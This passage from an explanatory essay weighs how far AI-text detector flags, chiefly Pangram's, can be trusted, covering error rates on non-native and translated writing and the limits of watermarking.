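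In the Notre Dame study, Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts but 26.6% of those in theology. Some of the theologians may have used AI, so these flags aren't confirmed errors. But scores tended to be higher for texts with more long words and academic vocabulary, which students learn to use. The researchers conclude that a school should treat a score as weak evidence, look at drafts and revision history, and ask the student to explain the work. The study covered published abstracts, so the exact rates may not apply to student essays.

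The linguist Emily Bender raises a different objection in *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026), pointing out that accuracy on a test set doesn't settle who wrote a particular text. She also criticizes Pangram for publishing some case studies that report only false positives and others that report only misses, and she places accusations against prize-winning African authors in a longer history of doubting Black writers' work. She is right about individual texts, but a flag still has some value. Anyone who uses one has to consider how closely the text resembles the test set and how likely AI use was to begin with.

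A flag from a recently tested detector seems good enough to start an inquiry, and seems to be strong evidence where the rules forbid machine wording and the text resembles those in the test. It isn't enough to punish a student where some AI help is allowed. Even Pangram, which sells a detector, takes roughly this view. Its *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection* compares a flag to a metal detector's alarm, which doesn't lead to an immediate arrest, and advises teachers to begin by talking with the student about how they wrote the essay.

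### Non-native writers

Much of the distrust of detectors in education goes back to a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues, in which detectors wrongly flagged most of the essays by non-native English writers. Newer results are far better for at least one product, Pangram. Version 3.3 flagged none of the same essays, according to its model card. Version 4 produced no false positives on 25,996 student essays, including those by English learners, in a more recent company test that Bender discusses.

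Both results are weaker than they look. The model card itself warns that developers can easily train on a public benchmark once it exists, and zero errors on 91 essays is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. Bender is suspicious of the second result because perfect scores often come from a flawed test, such as one whose texts were also in the training data. But the zero alone isn't suspicious, because at Pangram's claimed rate of one error in about 24,000 texts, a test the size of the second one would produce no errors about a third of the time. An outside test on unpublished essays by English learners would provide better evidence than either result.

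Translation remains a weak point. Pangram acknowledged a slight rise in false positives on human text run through Google Translate when it released version 3.3. The model card gives a rate of 0.17% for translated academic writing, against 0.02% for academic writing in English, though the 0.17% comes from a single error in 600 texts.

For non-native writers, the larger risk of being flagged may now come from using a chatbot to polish their essays. They have more reason than most to do this, and current detectors often flag polished text. If a school permits that help, a very low false positive rate on unassisted essays does little to protect these students.

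### Watermarks as an alternative

A watermark avoids many of these problems because the model's maker adds it deliberately, so a detector doesn't have to infer authorship from style. It can survive a change of model or a request to imitate a novelist, as long as the maker keeps adding it. But a watermark that Anthropic puts in Claude's text, for example, can't identify text from another company's chatbot or from an open model whose user has turned watermarking off. To widen coverage, the EU AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic text in a machine-readable way, with an exception for tools that only assist with standard editing. Bender thinks mandatory watermarking with heavy penalties would have prevented much of the present trouble. Rewriting can still remove a watermark, and a paraphraser removed Google's SynthID watermark from most texts that carried it. A missing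 watermark therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text.
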